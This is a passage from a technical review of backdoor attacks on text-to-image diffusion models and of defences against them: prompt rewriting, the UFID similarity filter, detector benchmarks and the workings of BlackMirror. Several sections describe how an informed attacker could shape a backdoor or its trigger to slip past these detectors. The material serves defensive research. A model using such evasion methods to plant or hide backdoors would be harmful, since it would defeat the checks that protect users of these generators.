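Some defenders alter prompts to stop the trigger from working. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, ran each prompt through a program before giving it to the model. The program replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with Latin ones, swaps some words for synonyms or translations ("white cat" becomes "white gato"), and adds or deletes random letters. In a model with a personalisation backdoor, "beautiful car" produced a Chow Chow, but the misspelling "beautful car" produced a car.

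This reduced the success rate of Rickrolling and the Textual Inversion version of the personalisation attack from 100% to zero. VillanDiffusion's success rate fell from about 100% to between 28% and 30%. However, Chew and colleagues used different settings for different attacks. Against Rickrolling, they altered half the words and limited how far the meaning could shift. Against VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee" trigger, they altered every word with no such limit. A defender who doesn't know the attack wouldn't know which settings to use.

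A trigger based on sentence structure was harder to break. In tests reported in *Trigger without Trace* (2025), it still worked in 35% of cases after this kind of alteration. The alteration also badly damaged the pictures generated from clean prompts.

In *PEPPER*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of altering prompts on an EvilEdit backdoor with the trigger "mb pen". PEPPER, their newer method, uses a language model to rewrite the prompt so that it describes something that looks similar in very different words, such as "beige beverage" for a latte, and to add a few harmless details. The table shows how often triggered prompts still produced the target, as judged by CLIP and by GPT-4o, and the FID on clean prompts (lower is better).

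| Change to the prompt | Target appears (CLIP) | Target appears (GPT-4o) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.1 |
| Synonyms for 10% of words | 100% | 100% | 22.0 |
| Synonyms for 50% of words | 100% | 100% | 36.6 |
| Synonyms for all words | 100% | 100% | 48.6 |
| Simple paraphrase | 100% | 99% | 11.2 |
| The 2024 method | 63% | 32% | 85.1 |
| PEPPER | 1% | 0% | 38.0 |

Replacing words with synonyms failed completely, partly because a backdoor can also affect words with similar meanings. In another EvilEdit model, "pretty neko" (*neko* is Japanese for cat) still produced the zebra meant for "beautiful cat". The 2024 method broke more triggers but did the most damage to clean pictures, probably because changing a letter can turn "pen" into "pan".

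Replacing every word with a synonym fails as a repair because it spoils clean pictures and leaves the trigger working. Those same effects might make it suitable for a similarity filter, which needs a change that alters clean pictures and spares the trigger. This is only a hint, because FID compares whole collections of pictures, not pictures made from the same request. Synonyms also wouldn't solve the problem that EvilEdit changes only one object.

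PEPPER lengthens prompts because many word triggers become weaker in long ones. With short prompts such as "a photo of beautiful cat", EvilEdit produced its target every time. When the researchers added the trigger to everyday captions instead, its success rate fell to 2%, as measured with CLIP. Rickrolling's success rate fell from 100% to between 50% and 67%, depending on the trigger, while VillanDiffusion's stayed close to 100% with the trigger "latte coffee".

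Chew and colleagues attribute this to attention. The words' shares of attention add up to one, so if $M$ words had equal shares, each would get $1/M$, and adding words would dilute the trigger. But some triggers take far more than an equal share, and the test changed more than the length. In one example, the researchers added "beautiful cat" to a caption about a person on a bed. The model may have left the cat out of the image, and then the backdoor would have had nothing to turn into a zebra.

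UFID's extra phrase also lengthens the prompt, which can weaken a trigger more than expected, especially when the user's prompt is short. If attention were spread equally across words, a two-word trigger in a five-word prompt would receive 40% of it. Adding "Kitchen Dish Washer" would reduce this to 25%. In a 20-word prompt, the same phrase would reduce the trigger's share only from 10% to 9%.

Someone running a similarity filter should leave the user's words alone and add just enough to vary the picture, whereas a defender who wants to disable triggers should heavily reword the prompt while keeping the picture the same. If the filter's addition is too weak, clean pictures look alike and cause false alarms, but if it is too strong, the trigger may break and the filter will miss the attack.

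The two methods can also work together, because the filter can still catch a trigger that survives rewriting. On everyday captions, the trigger "latte coffee" produced its target 81% of the time after PEPPER had rewritten the prompt. When UFID also checked the rewritten prompts, this fell to 9% as measured with CLIP and to zero as measured with GPT-4o. A filter that blocked every request would also reduce the success rate to zero, so a defender would need to know how many clean requests UFID blocked.

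Breaking a trigger can also help to find it. NDDL, the white-box detector in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, replaces each word in a prompt in turn with several words that carry little meaning. If this sharply reduces the prompt's anomaly score, the word is probably part of the trigger. NDDL identified every trigger word in 98.8% of prompts with a one-word trigger and 89.2% of those with a whole-sentence trigger.

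### Tests on a sentence-structure trigger

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* compares detectors on four attacks with explicit triggers, such as odd characters or particular words, and on the sentence-structure attack from *Trigger without Trace*. All the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and MS-COCO captions. For three of the explicit attacks, the researchers drew 1,000 captions and put the trigger in half of them. For the fourth, EvilEdit, they used 500 random captions as clean prompts and made the triggered prompts from 500 captions that mentioned a cat.

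The table gives AUROCs for the detectors, which include UFID. T2IShield appears twice because it has two tests. DAA, a later method from the T2IShield team, tracks how attention changes during denoising.

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID (black-box) | 0.374 | 0.999 | 0.287 | 0.490 | 0.137 |
| T2IShield, simpler test | 0.999 | 0.733 | 0.723 | 0.363 | 0.409 |
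| T2IShield, classifier | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.998 | 0.450 | 0.055 |
| DAA, simpler version | 0.840 | 0.748 | 0.876 | 0.791 | 0.721 |
| DAA, fuller version | 0.960 | 0.820 | 0.973 | 0.766 | 0.783 |
| NaviT2I | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.708 | 0.549 |
| SET | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.834 | 0.929 |

Every detector except SET scored at least nine points lower on the sentence-structure trigger than it averaged on the explicit ones. NaviT2I's drop makes sense because it looks for a single word with an unusually large effect, and a grammatical pattern may not have one.

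UFID's AUROC of 0.137 is far worse than guessing. In 86% of pairs, the triggered request had a lower similarity score than the clean one. A filter that flagged unusually low similarity would have reached 0.863 on this attack, but it would have failed against VillanDiffusion. SET avoids this problem because it flags departures from normal in either direction.

One possible explanation, based on the counts in the five-image example, is that the trigger works in the user's prompt but in few of the copies, so the mixed pairs pull the score below that of a clean request. This can't fully explain the results, because UFID's AUROC was also below 0.5 against Rickrolling and BadT2I, whose triggers should survive an added phrase. Two other teams tested UFID against BadT2I with the same model version and also with MS-COCO captions, and got AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.62, not 0.287. Something else about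 the set-up in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* seems to have lowered UFID's AUROCs. Measuring how much the added phrases contributed would require counting how many of the altered copies still produced the target.

UFID's accuracy on the sentence-structure trigger was 50.0%, and its AUROC was 0.137. With an AUROC that low, a threshold in the middle of the scores would have made the filter flag more clean requests than triggered ones, and accuracy would have been well below 50%. The filter must therefore have flagged almost everything or almost nothing. SET's threshold also worked poorly. Its accuracy was 64.9%, whereas an AUROC of 0.929 would allow about 85% if its scores followed bell curves with equal spread.

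Chen and colleagues found that UFID flagged about 20% of triggered requests when the trigger was a sentence's meaning. It flagged 86% of triggered requests for the VillanDiffusion attack and 19% of requests to a model with no backdoor.

BlackMirror could have similar trouble, although it doesn't measure overall similarity. To check a suspicion, it removes correctly drawn objects from the prompt and generates new pictures. Li and colleagues reason that these objects have nothing to do with the trigger, which is sensible when the trigger is a strange character. But if the trigger is a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, and the model has drawn the garden correctly, removing "garden" may disable the backdoor. None of the attacks they tested uses this kind of trigger.

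### An attacker who knows about the filter

Guan and colleagues tested an informed attacker who mixed ordinary pictures into the Mickey Mouse backdoor's target set. This weakened detection, but the backdoor soon stopped producing Mickey Mouse. Judging by the pair counts, this is a poor trade for an attacker who wants a fixed image. If the attacker lowers the similarity score by cutting a batch from five target pictures to three, the attack fails on about 40% of triggered requests.

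The test measures less precisely how quickly the backdoor fails. Guan and colleagues treated an average squared error of 0.15 as failure, but half the pictures could still be perfect copies at that average if the other half had an error of 0.3 each. However, the error rose abruptly, which suggests that the backdoor stopped working altogether.

An object swap doesn't require that sacrifice, because the rest of the picture can vary freely. When Guan and colleagues tested a BadT2I backdoor that turns motorbikes into bicycles, the scores for clean and triggered requests were hard to tell apart even without any attempt to evade the filter.

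Their test also leaves out an attacker who relies on a fragile trigger instead of varied pictures. Such a backdoor could return the same fixed image for every request with the exact trigger and still pass the filter, because the phrases added to the copies would disable it. However, the backdoor would also fail when users happened to add a few words of their own.

A defender could respond by repeating some requests unchanged. Every copy of a triggered request then contains the trigger, whatever form it takes, and a fixed-image backdoor should return the same picture each time. This works only if the service draws new starting noise for each request, because otherwise clean requests would also return matching pictures.

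## Clean requests that look like backdoors

UFID flags any request whose images are too similar, so it can flag clean requests too. A clean request can produce similar images because the starting noise was reused, the prompt was very detailed, the generator memorised images from its training data, or its outputs generally vary little. A badly chosen threshold can also cause UFID to flag images with an ordinary degree of similarity.

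When Li and colleagues tested UFID, it flagged an average of 48.78% of clean requests with their first set of targets and 58.63% with the second, so a customer with an innocent prompt had a roughly even chance of getting the picture.

### Prompts that leave little to chance

Images of a plain white mug on a white background, seen from the front in studio light, barely change with the random starting noise, so any variety has to come from the phrases that UFID adds to the prompt. An online shop might send prompts like this all day, and would then get far more than its share of false alarms.

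Short prompts can give uniform pictures too. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) compared vague prompts, such as one for a dog playing in the grass, with versions that added a detail like the dog's colour. One older model drew refrigerators in few colours when the prompt didn't specify one, although it could draw other colours on request. In a model whose training data the researchers could examine, the variety of the output correlated with the variety of the training pictures at 0.85. A clean request may therefore look suspicious if photographers nearly always shoot its subject the same way.

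The UFID tests are only weak evidence of how much the prompt affects similarity. In the tests by Li and colleagues, clean pictures had an average similarity of 0.82 for VillanDiffusion and 0.75 for BadT2I. The sample prompts for VillanDiffusion describe whole scenes, such as an untouched slice of cheesecake on fine china, while those for BadT2I are often as short as "A dog rests". But Rickrolling's sample prompts are also short, and its clean average was 0.80. The models also differed, so we can't tell from these averages how much of the difference came from the prompts.

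### Memorised pictures

Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used similarity between outputs to find memorised training images. They took 350,000 captions of pictures that appeared many times in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 images from each caption, and searched for large groups of near-identical results. A model that keeps producing the same picture from different noise has probably memorised it. UFID relies on the same signal, so it can't distinguish a memorised photo from an attacker's fixed image.

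The search recovered only about 100 training pictures, or one for every 3,500 captions, even though the team had picked the captions most likely to reproduce them. Memorisation therefore can't explain a false positive rate near 50%. It may matter more for famous paintings, logos and film posters, which appear many times in the training data and which people often request.

UFID's added phrases might also prevent some of these false alarms. If the model needs nearly the exact caption to reproduce a picture, an extra phrase could stop it from doing so, just as it can disable a fragile trigger. If the model reproduces the picture anyway and UFID flags the request, the warning may still be useful to the service, because giving a customer a copy of somebody's photo can cause copyright or privacy problems.

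### Newer and faster generators

Newer models tend to follow prompts better but vary less when a prompt is vague. Teotia and colleagues found that models got better at drawing a requested attribute as they grew from 1.5 billion to 8.1 billion weights, but showed less variety when the prompt didn't specify one.

Distillation, which trains a fast model to imitate a slower one in far fewer denoising steps, can reduce variety further. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025), Gandikota and Bau timed a 50-step version of Stable Diffusion XL at 9.22 seconds per image and a distilled four-step version at 0.64 seconds. A distilled model would generate UFID's four extra images much faster, but this is also the kind of model whose clean images are hardest to distinguish from triggered ones.

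Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, measured this loss of diversity. They gave each model 100 prompts, generated ten images per prompt from different noise, and used CLIP to compare all 45 pairs of images for each prompt. Their diversity score is one minus the mean cosine similarity, so subtracting the score from one gives the mean similarity, which is what UFID is meant to calculate.

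| Generator | Mean similarity, original | Mean similarity, four-step student |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.852 | 0.866 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.846 | 0.868 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.860 | 0.910 |

All of these pictures came from ordinary prompts, yet the figure for the FLUX student is close to the 0.93 that Li and colleagues measured on an older model for triggered requests under Rickrolling's hidden prompt. The two studies used different prompts, and Tang and colleagues didn't add random phrases that would have made the pictures more varied. The comparison can't give a false positive rate, but it shows that clean pictures may be nearly as similar to one another as copies of a fixed image, whose similarity can't exceed 1.

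One cause is the goal that many students train towards. It minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's pictures depart from the teacher's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{student}}\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{student}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(x)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that each model generates picture $x$, and the average is over pictures that the student generates. The loss rises a lot when the student generates a picture that the teacher is unlikely to generate. Pictures that the student never generates don't enter the average, so the student can stop generating a whole kind of picture with little increase in the loss.

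Distilled models lose much of their variety in the first step. Gandikota and Bau found that these models settle the layout almost at once, whereas the original models take about 30% of their steps. When Tang and colleagues had the teacher do the first part of the process and left the student's other three steps unchanged, variety rose for 98 of 100 prompts. They then trained a small correction to the student's first step, which lowered the FLUX student's similarity from 0.910 to 0.874. A provider could install such a correction, but not a customer who sees only pictures.

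### When triggered pictures vary more

In the September 2026 tests in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, UFID had an AUROC of 40.1% against Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Taken at face value, this means that when a clean request was paired with a backdoored one, the clean request's pictures were more alike about 60% of the time. UFID assumes the backdoored request's pictures will be more alike, so its assumption was backwards for this model and attack.

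Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered requests it would typically move an AUROC by little more than one percentage point. UFID's accuracy of 42.2% also supports this conclusion. With equal numbers of clean and triggered requests, that accuracy means the rate at which the filter flagged requests was about 16 percentage points higher for clean requests than for triggered ones.

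The prompts may be responsible. If Rickrolling replaced a long, detailed DiffusionDB prompt with a short hidden one, the noise would determine more of each picture, and the triggered pictures would vary more. Alternatively, as with EvilEdit, the backdoor may have worked only some of the time. Counting how many pictures in each batch showed the target would help distinguish these explanations.

Newer models don't always reverse the scores. On PixArt-α, another diffusion transformer, UFID's AUROC was 50.6%, about the same as guessing. Its average across five attacks was 63% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 62% on the larger Stable Diffusion XL, though against EvilEdit it was higher on the larger model, at 67% compared with 62%. A model's age or size doesn't reliably predict how well UFID will work, so a defender would have to test it on each new model.

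### A threshold from unrelated prompts

UFID sets its similarity threshold using pictures generated from unrelated prompts, but the pictures it compares in a test come from prompts that are mostly the same. Five pictures of dogs with umbrellas are likely to resemble one another more than a picture of a dog resembles one of a bridge, so a clean request could exceed the threshold.

This is an inference from how the rule works, and Guan and colleagues don't report testing it directly. Their data could have hidden the problem. Even unrelated captions for faces or Pokémon produce pictures with a common subject, which would have raised the threshold. Prompts for everyday scenes have less in common and should give a lower threshold.

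Distilled models could make the mismatch worse. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) points out that such a model may produce realistic pictures across different prompts but repetitive ones for any single prompt. This loss of variety would raise the test scores, which are based on comparisons within a prompt, but would hardly change the threshold, which is based on comparisons across prompts.

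The VillanDiffusion results show how much it may matter where the threshold is set. In Li and colleagues' tests, UFID's false positive rate was 0% with one fixed image as the target and 66% with another. The target shouldn't affect a clean request, because nothing has triggered the backdoor. UFID's recall also rose, from 83% to 96%. A lower threshold in the second test would raise both figures, though different clean prompts or side effects of training the two models could have contributed. The 0% comes from about 32 clean requests, so the true rate could be as high as 11%, still far below 66%.

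Other results count against the inference. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, UFID flagged only about 3% of clean requests to models with EvilEdit, which suggests the threshold was too high. This may be because the formula for UFID's score is ambiguous, and a team that followed the formula literally would get few scores above the threshold. Li and colleagues report average scores of up to 0.94, which neither reading of the formula can produce with five images, so they probably used the plain mean. If they also kept UFID's threshold rule, their false positive rates are a better guide to how the filter behaves when the score and threshold are on the same scale.

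A simple experiment would settle the matter. On a model known to be clean, a researcher could run UFID on several hundred ordinary prompts with its usual threshold, then repeat the test with a threshold based on complete batches. For the second threshold, the filter would make five pictures for each of 20 clean prompts, exactly as in a real test, and take the highest of the 20 batch scores. If later requests resemble those 20, a new clean batch is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 21, so the chance that it has the highest score is

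$$\frac{1}{20+1} \approx 4.8\%$$

If the usual threshold flagged about half of the clean requests and the new one about 5%, the mismatch would be the main cause of the false alarms. Something else would be the main cause if both flagged similar numbers. Setting the new threshold takes 100 pictures instead of 20, which is little extra work for a one-off job. The new threshold would probably let more triggered requests through, especially for backdoors that barely change the similarity score.

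### One correct flag in 600

A false positive rate of 49% is worse in practice than it looks on a test set where half the requests contain a trigger. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 100,000 requests and 100 of them contain a trigger. With UFID's average recall of 79.55% and false positive rate of 48.78% on the first set of targets, the filter would catch about 80 triggered requests and wrongly flag about 48,700 clean ones, so only about one flag in 600 would be correct.

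The table shows the same calculation for other results. Chen and colleagues measured 86% recall against VillanDiffusion and a 19% false positive rate on a model with no backdoor. The last row optimistically assumes that the batch-based threshold works as calculated and does not lower recall.

| Figures used | Triggered requests caught | Clean requests flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, first targets | 80 | 48,731 | 1 in 614 |
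| Li and colleagues, second targets | 66 | 58,571 | 1 in 882 |
| Chen and colleagues | 86 | 18,981 | 1 in 222 |
| Batch-based threshold | 80 | 4,757 | 1 in 61 |

On the first row's figures, a UFID flag raises the chance that a request is triggered from 1 in 1,000 to only 1 in 614, so a flag is weak evidence of a trigger. If the model has no backdoor, which the service can't rule out, every flag is a false positive.

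For half the flags to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take nearly 3,800 clean requests without a false alarm. Li and colleagues used about 25 to 35 clean requests per attack, which is enough to reveal a very high false positive rate but not to confirm a very low one.

### What a service could do with a flag

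Blocking every flagged request, as UFID does by default, would turn away nearly half of all customers in the example. Some would reword their prompts and try again. Customers who need uniform pictures, such as the shop with its white mugs, might never get them.

Regenerating the picture with the same model doesn't help much, because a reliable backdoor will produce its target again. Running UFID a second time would remove some false alarms caused by unlucky noise, but a clean prompt that naturally gives similar pictures would probably be flagged again.

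A second model from an unrelated source is more promising, because it is unlikely to have the same backdoor. UFID already generates 500,000 pictures for the 100,000 requests, so redrawing the flagged requests would add less than 10% to that total. But the second model would then serve about half of the customers, and a provider that trusts it that much could use it for everyone.

Logging reduces customers' privacy, because the service keeps their prompts, but it does them no other harm and lets the service combine weak evidence. Suppose all 100 triggered requests contain the same odd character. UFID would flag about 80 of them, compared with about 49 of 100 ordinary requests. That count typically varies by five by chance, so a difference of 31 would stand out even if the service checked many thousands of characters and phrases. Innocent phrases such as "passport photo" would stand out too,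 so somebody would have to look at the pictures. The method also works only if UFID can detect the backdoor at least weakly. Against the partial changes in the second set of targets, UFID flagged 60% of triggered requests and 57% of clean ones, a difference far too small to notice in 100 requests.

The remaining option is to pass flagged requests to a more careful check. This makes sense when the first check is much faster than the second, but Li and colleagues timed UFID at 23.96 seconds per request and BlackMirror at 25.48, only 6% longer. Running UFID on every request and BlackMirror on the flagged 49% would take about 36 seconds per request on average. Running BlackMirror on every request would be faster and would also check the one-fifth of triggered requests that UFID lets through.

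## Comparing the image with the prompt instead

If a user asks for a dog and gets a cat, one picture is enough to reveal the mistake. UFID misses it because it compares pictures only with one another. The simplest way to compare a picture with its prompt is to measure how similar their CLIP embeddings are. Li and colleagues tested this idea before building BlackMirror. For a prompt $x$ and an image $I$, the score is the cosine similarity

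$$s = S(\phi_t(x), \phi_i(I))$$

where $\phi_t$ and $\phi_i$ are CLIP's text and image encoders. The filter flags a request if $s$ falls below a threshold. It needs no altered prompts and no extra images.

### One score for the whole picture

Clean requests score only about 0.3 on this measure, so the relevant figure is how far below that a triggered request scores. The table lists average scores for eight backdoors, largest drop first.

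| Backdoor | Clean | Triggered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation, dog to cat | 0.3158 | 0.2129 | 0.1029 |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 0.2920 | 0.1979 | 0.0941 |
| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | 0.3183 | 0.2506 | 0.0677 |
| EvilEdit, dog to cat | 0.3167 | 0.2768 | 0.0399 |
| Rickrolling, black and white | 0.3199 | 0.2917 | 0.0282 |
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 0.3206 | 0.3046 | 0.0160 |
| BadT2I, black and white | 0.3206 | 0.3190 | 0.0016 |
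| BadT2I, patch | 0.3206 | 0.3203 | 0.0003 |

CLIP reduces the whole picture to one embedding, so a picture that mostly matches the prompt can score well even if one object is wrong. If the prompt asks for a dog sitting in an umbrella on a road, BadT2I replaces the dog with a cat, but the picture still shows an umbrella, a road and a furry animal with four legs. Rickrolling's hidden prompt also produces a cat, but without the umbrella or the road, and the similarity score drops four times as far as it does with BadT2I.

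A patch, such as a small tower, is even harder to catch this way because the picture still contains everything the user asked for. Style changes cause a similar problem, since most prompts don't mention colour and a black-and-white picture of a dog still matches a prompt for a dog.

The CLIP check averaged an F1 of 65.6% with the first set of targets and 67.5% with the second, about what a filter that flags everything would get. Scoring regions of the picture separately raised the first average to 71.1%. This helped with patches and object swaps but not with styles.

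### Why UFID's extension scored higher

Guan and colleagues had already proposed adding a CLIP comparison to UFID to deal with BadT2I. Their extra term is

$$\mathrm{Corre}(x,y) = -\langle \mathrm{CLIP}(y), \mathrm{CLIP}(x)\rangle$$

where $y$ is the image. The minus sign makes the term rise when image and prompt match poorly. They multiply the graph density score by one less than the number of images and add the new term. With five images, the result is

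$$2\bar S - s$$

where $\bar S$ is the mean similarity between the images and $s$ is the match between image and prompt.

To test this, they had ChatGPT write 100 prompts for each kind of BadT2I backdoor, then added the trigger to each prompt. The AUROC was 0.94 for the object swap, 0.90 for the patch and 0.86 for the style. These results are surprisingly good, since the method adds two scores that both do badly against BadT2I in the tests by Li and colleagues.

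Part of the difference comes from the choice of measure. Guan and colleagues give the example of an object swap that turns motorbikes into bicycles. Against the same swap, the CLIP check had an F1 of only 27%. It caught 4 of 25 triggered requests and wrongly flagged just 1 of 25 clean ones, so its threshold was probably too strict. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, those rates would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.70.

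Adding UFID's similarity score to the CLIP score should improve detection very little. UFID flagged 72% of triggered requests and 68% of clean ones for the same swap. If UFID's errors were independent of CLIP's, the best combination of the two would reach an AUROC of about 0.71, far below 0.94.

Differences in the prompts may explain some of the remaining gap. Based on Li and colleagues' averages, the dog-to-cat trigger should raise the combined score by about 0.033. With that increase, an AUROC of 0.94 would require the combined scores to have a standard deviation of about 0.015. But their detection rates suggest that the CLIP score alone has a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 to 0.05. Guan and colleagues' prompts would therefore have to be much more uniform than Li and colleagues', or their backdoor much stronger.

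Another possibility is that the trigger itself lowered the match score. CLIP encodes the whole prompt, so a trigger that changes the text embedding could reduce the score even if the picture matched the rest of the prompt perfectly. This could help explain the patch result, because a patch hardly affects how well a picture matches its prompt. However, BadT2I's invisible character seems to have had almost no such effect in Li and colleagues' patch test. Scoring one clean picture against the same prompt with and without the trigger would show whether the trigger lowers the score.

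Later comparisons describe and test UFID as a similarity filter without this extra term, so the figure of 0.94 still lacks independent support.

### How BlackMirror finds the wrong object

BlackMirror avoids the problem of a single score by comparing the picture with the prompt one object at a time. A language model, Qwen-8B, reads the prompt, and a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers written questions about the picture. The defender runs both models, so BlackMirror needs no access to the image generator's weights.

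Li and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "a dog sits in an opened umbrella on the road", which also contains BadT2I's invisible trigger. The language model lists the objects in the prompt:

$$O_{\text{ins}} = \{\text{dog, umbrella, road}\}$$

The vision-language model then lists the objects in the picture. Its answers vary a little from one attempt to the next, so BlackMirror asks the same question $K$ times and takes a majority vote:

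$$O_{\text{res}} = \left\{\,o : \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[o \in O_k] \ge \lceil K/2 \rceil \right\}$$

Here $O_k$ is the list from attempt $k$, and $\mathbb{1}[o \in O_k]$ is 1 if object $o$ is on that list and 0 otherwise. The brackets around $K/2$ mean rounding up. The published settings produce five lists, so an object must appear on at least three to be kept. If "tree" appears on three lists and "fence" on only one, only "tree" is kept. In the example, the final list is cat, umbrella, road and tree.

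Voting reduced the false positive rate on object swaps by about five percentage points. It also saved about four seconds per request because it left fewer doubtful objects to check later.

BlackMirror next sorts the objects into three groups:

$$O_{\text{safe}} = O_{\text{ins}} \cap O_{\text{res}}, \quad O_{\text{new}} = O_{\text{res}} \setminus O_{\text{safe}}, \quad O_{\text{lost}} = O_{\text{ins}} \setminus O_{\text{safe}}$$

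The umbrella and the road are safe because they appear in both lists. The cat and the tree are new, and the dog is lost. The language model matches synonyms, and also words where one is a kind of the other, so a prompt for an animal would match a picture of a cat.

The backdoor added the cat and removed the dog, but it didn't cause the tree, since roads often have trees beside them. To separate the backdoor's effects from ordinary additions, BlackMirror randomly removes safe objects from the prompt and generates five new pictures. One altered prompt might ask for a dog on the road, and another for a dog in an umbrella. The invisible trigger stays in every prompt, so the cat should keep appearing, while the tree should appear only sometimes.

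For each new picture, the vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image contains a cat. BlackMirror reads the model's raw scores for the two answers, $l_{\text{yes}}$ and $l_{\text{no}}$, and turns them into a probability that object $o$ is in picture $i$:

$$s^{(i)}(o) = \frac{e^{l_{\text{yes}}^{(i)}}}{e^{l_{\text{yes}}^{(i)}} + e^{l_{\text{no}}^{(i)}}}$$

It then averages over the $N$ new pictures. A new object scores highly if it keeps appearing, and a lost object if it stays missing:

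$$\bar s(o) = \frac{s^{(1)}(o) + \dots + s^{(N)}(o)}{N}, \qquad s_{\text{new}}(o) = \bar s(o), \qquad s_{\text{lost}}(o) = 1 - \bar s(o)$$

The table shows how this might work for the dog-to-cat request, with invented probabilities.

| Deviation | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat present | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
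| Tree present | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Dog missing | 0.9996 | 0.9990 | 0.9997 | 0.9992 | 0.9995 | 0.9994 |

The final score is the highest mean, here 0.9998 for the cat. BlackMirror flags the request if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which Li and colleagues set at 0.999.

That threshold is strict enough that a deviation must appear in all five pictures to count. If the cat were missing from one, its mean could not exceed about 0.8. If a backdoor worked in 80% of pictures, independently each time, the cat would appear in all five only 33% of the time, and BlackMirror would miss many triggered requests. In the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, BadT2I's cat appeared in only 40% of pictures. BlackMirror's 90% recall against this swap suggests that the backdoor was far more reliable in Li and colleagues' tests, at least on the prompts where it worked at all.

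### Patches and styles

A list of objects may not reveal a pasted square or a change of style, so BlackMirror runs two more checks on the same pictures.

To detect patches, BlackMirror uses the vision-language model to check whether any region looks as if it came from a different image, and the language model to check whether the prompt called for a patch, logo, watermark or QR code. If the picture has a patch that the user didn't request, BlackMirror looks for one in the five new pictures too. The defender doesn't need to know what the patch looks like or where it will be.

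The vision-language model classifies the image's style as oil painting, watercolour, sketch, black and white, cyberpunk, pixel art or none of these. If it detects a style that isn't in the prompt, BlackMirror checks whether the new pictures also have it.

Both checks are much more lenient than the one for objects. They require only that "yes" score higher than "no", meaning a probability above 0.5. In Li and colleagues' illustrations, the patch has a probability of 0.873 and the black-and-white style 0.919, so both would fail the 0.999 threshold used for objects.

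BlackMirror flags a request if any of its three checks finds a persistent deviation. This covers more attacks but also gives each clean request three chances to cause a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged 5% of clean requests independently, the three together would flag 14%. Extending the method to ten kinds of attack, with one check for each, would raise that to 40%.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

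The table gives BlackMirror's recall, false positive rate (FPR) and F1, in per cent, for both sets of targets. Li and colleagues used the same targets for UFID.

| Backdoor | Recall, first target | FPR | F1 | Recall, second target | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 100.0 | 28.1 | 80.0 | 96.0 | 8.0 | 94.1 |
| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | 100.0 | 4.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 4.0 | 98.0 |
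| BadT2I, object | 90.0 | 14.3 | 87.0 | 52.0 | 20.0 | 60.5 |
| EvilEdit | 85.7 | 10.3 | 85.7 | 90.5 | 10.3 | 88.4 |
| Personalisation | 95.7 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 90.0 | 13.3 | 85.7 |
| BadT2I, patch | 96.0 | 16.0 | 90.6 | 100.0 | 24.0 | 89.3 |
| Rickrolling, style | 100.0 | 20.0 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 4.0 | 98.0 |
| BadT2I, style | 96.0 | 28.0 | 85.7 | 92.0 | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| Average | 95.4 | 15.1 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 11.0 | 88.5 |

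With the first targets, BlackMirror's average F1 was 89.46%, compared with 72.29% for UFID, and its average false positive rate was 15.09%, compared with 48.78%. The conference abstract by Li and colleagues describes these differences as gains of over 15% and over 30%, meaning percentage points. The F1 gap was larger with the second targets, where BlackMirror scored 88.5% and UFID scored 58.7%.

Each set contains only about 50 requests, so small differences between rows mean little. BlackMirror's advantage over UFID on partial changes is too large and consistent to be due to chance, though it may partly reflect differences in how the team tested the two methods. UFID did better in one row, VillanDiffusion with the first target, where its F1 was 90.9%. BlackMirror caught every triggered request there but also flagged 28% of the clean ones.

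The paper's text understates the false positive rates for object swaps. It reports rates below 5% and names BadT2I and EvilEdit as examples, but the results table lists 14.29% and 10.34% for those two. The table's figures agree with the published precision and recall, so the error is presumably in the text.

In the same paper, NaviT2I, the white-box detector that uses neuron activations, had an average F1 of 87.1%, slightly below BlackMirror's, but its false positive rate of 9.3% was clearly lower. Access to the model's internal signals still seems to help a defender avoid false alarms.

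Most of BlackMirror's success depends on checking whether a deviation from the prompt persists. Without that step, it wrongly flagged 93.06% of clean requests on average, and every clean request for seven of the eight backdoors, because nearly every picture contains something its prompt didn't mention or lacks something it did.

For the dog-to-cat swap, one new picture reduced the false positive rate from 100% to 25%, and five reduced it to 14%. For VillanDiffusion, the rate was 56% with one new picture and 28% with five. BlackMirror detected the style backdoor about as well with one new picture as with more.

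Li and colleagues also tried asking the vision-language model directly, without BlackMirror's other steps. That approach averaged an F1 of 69.3%, so the improvement can't come from the vision-language model alone.

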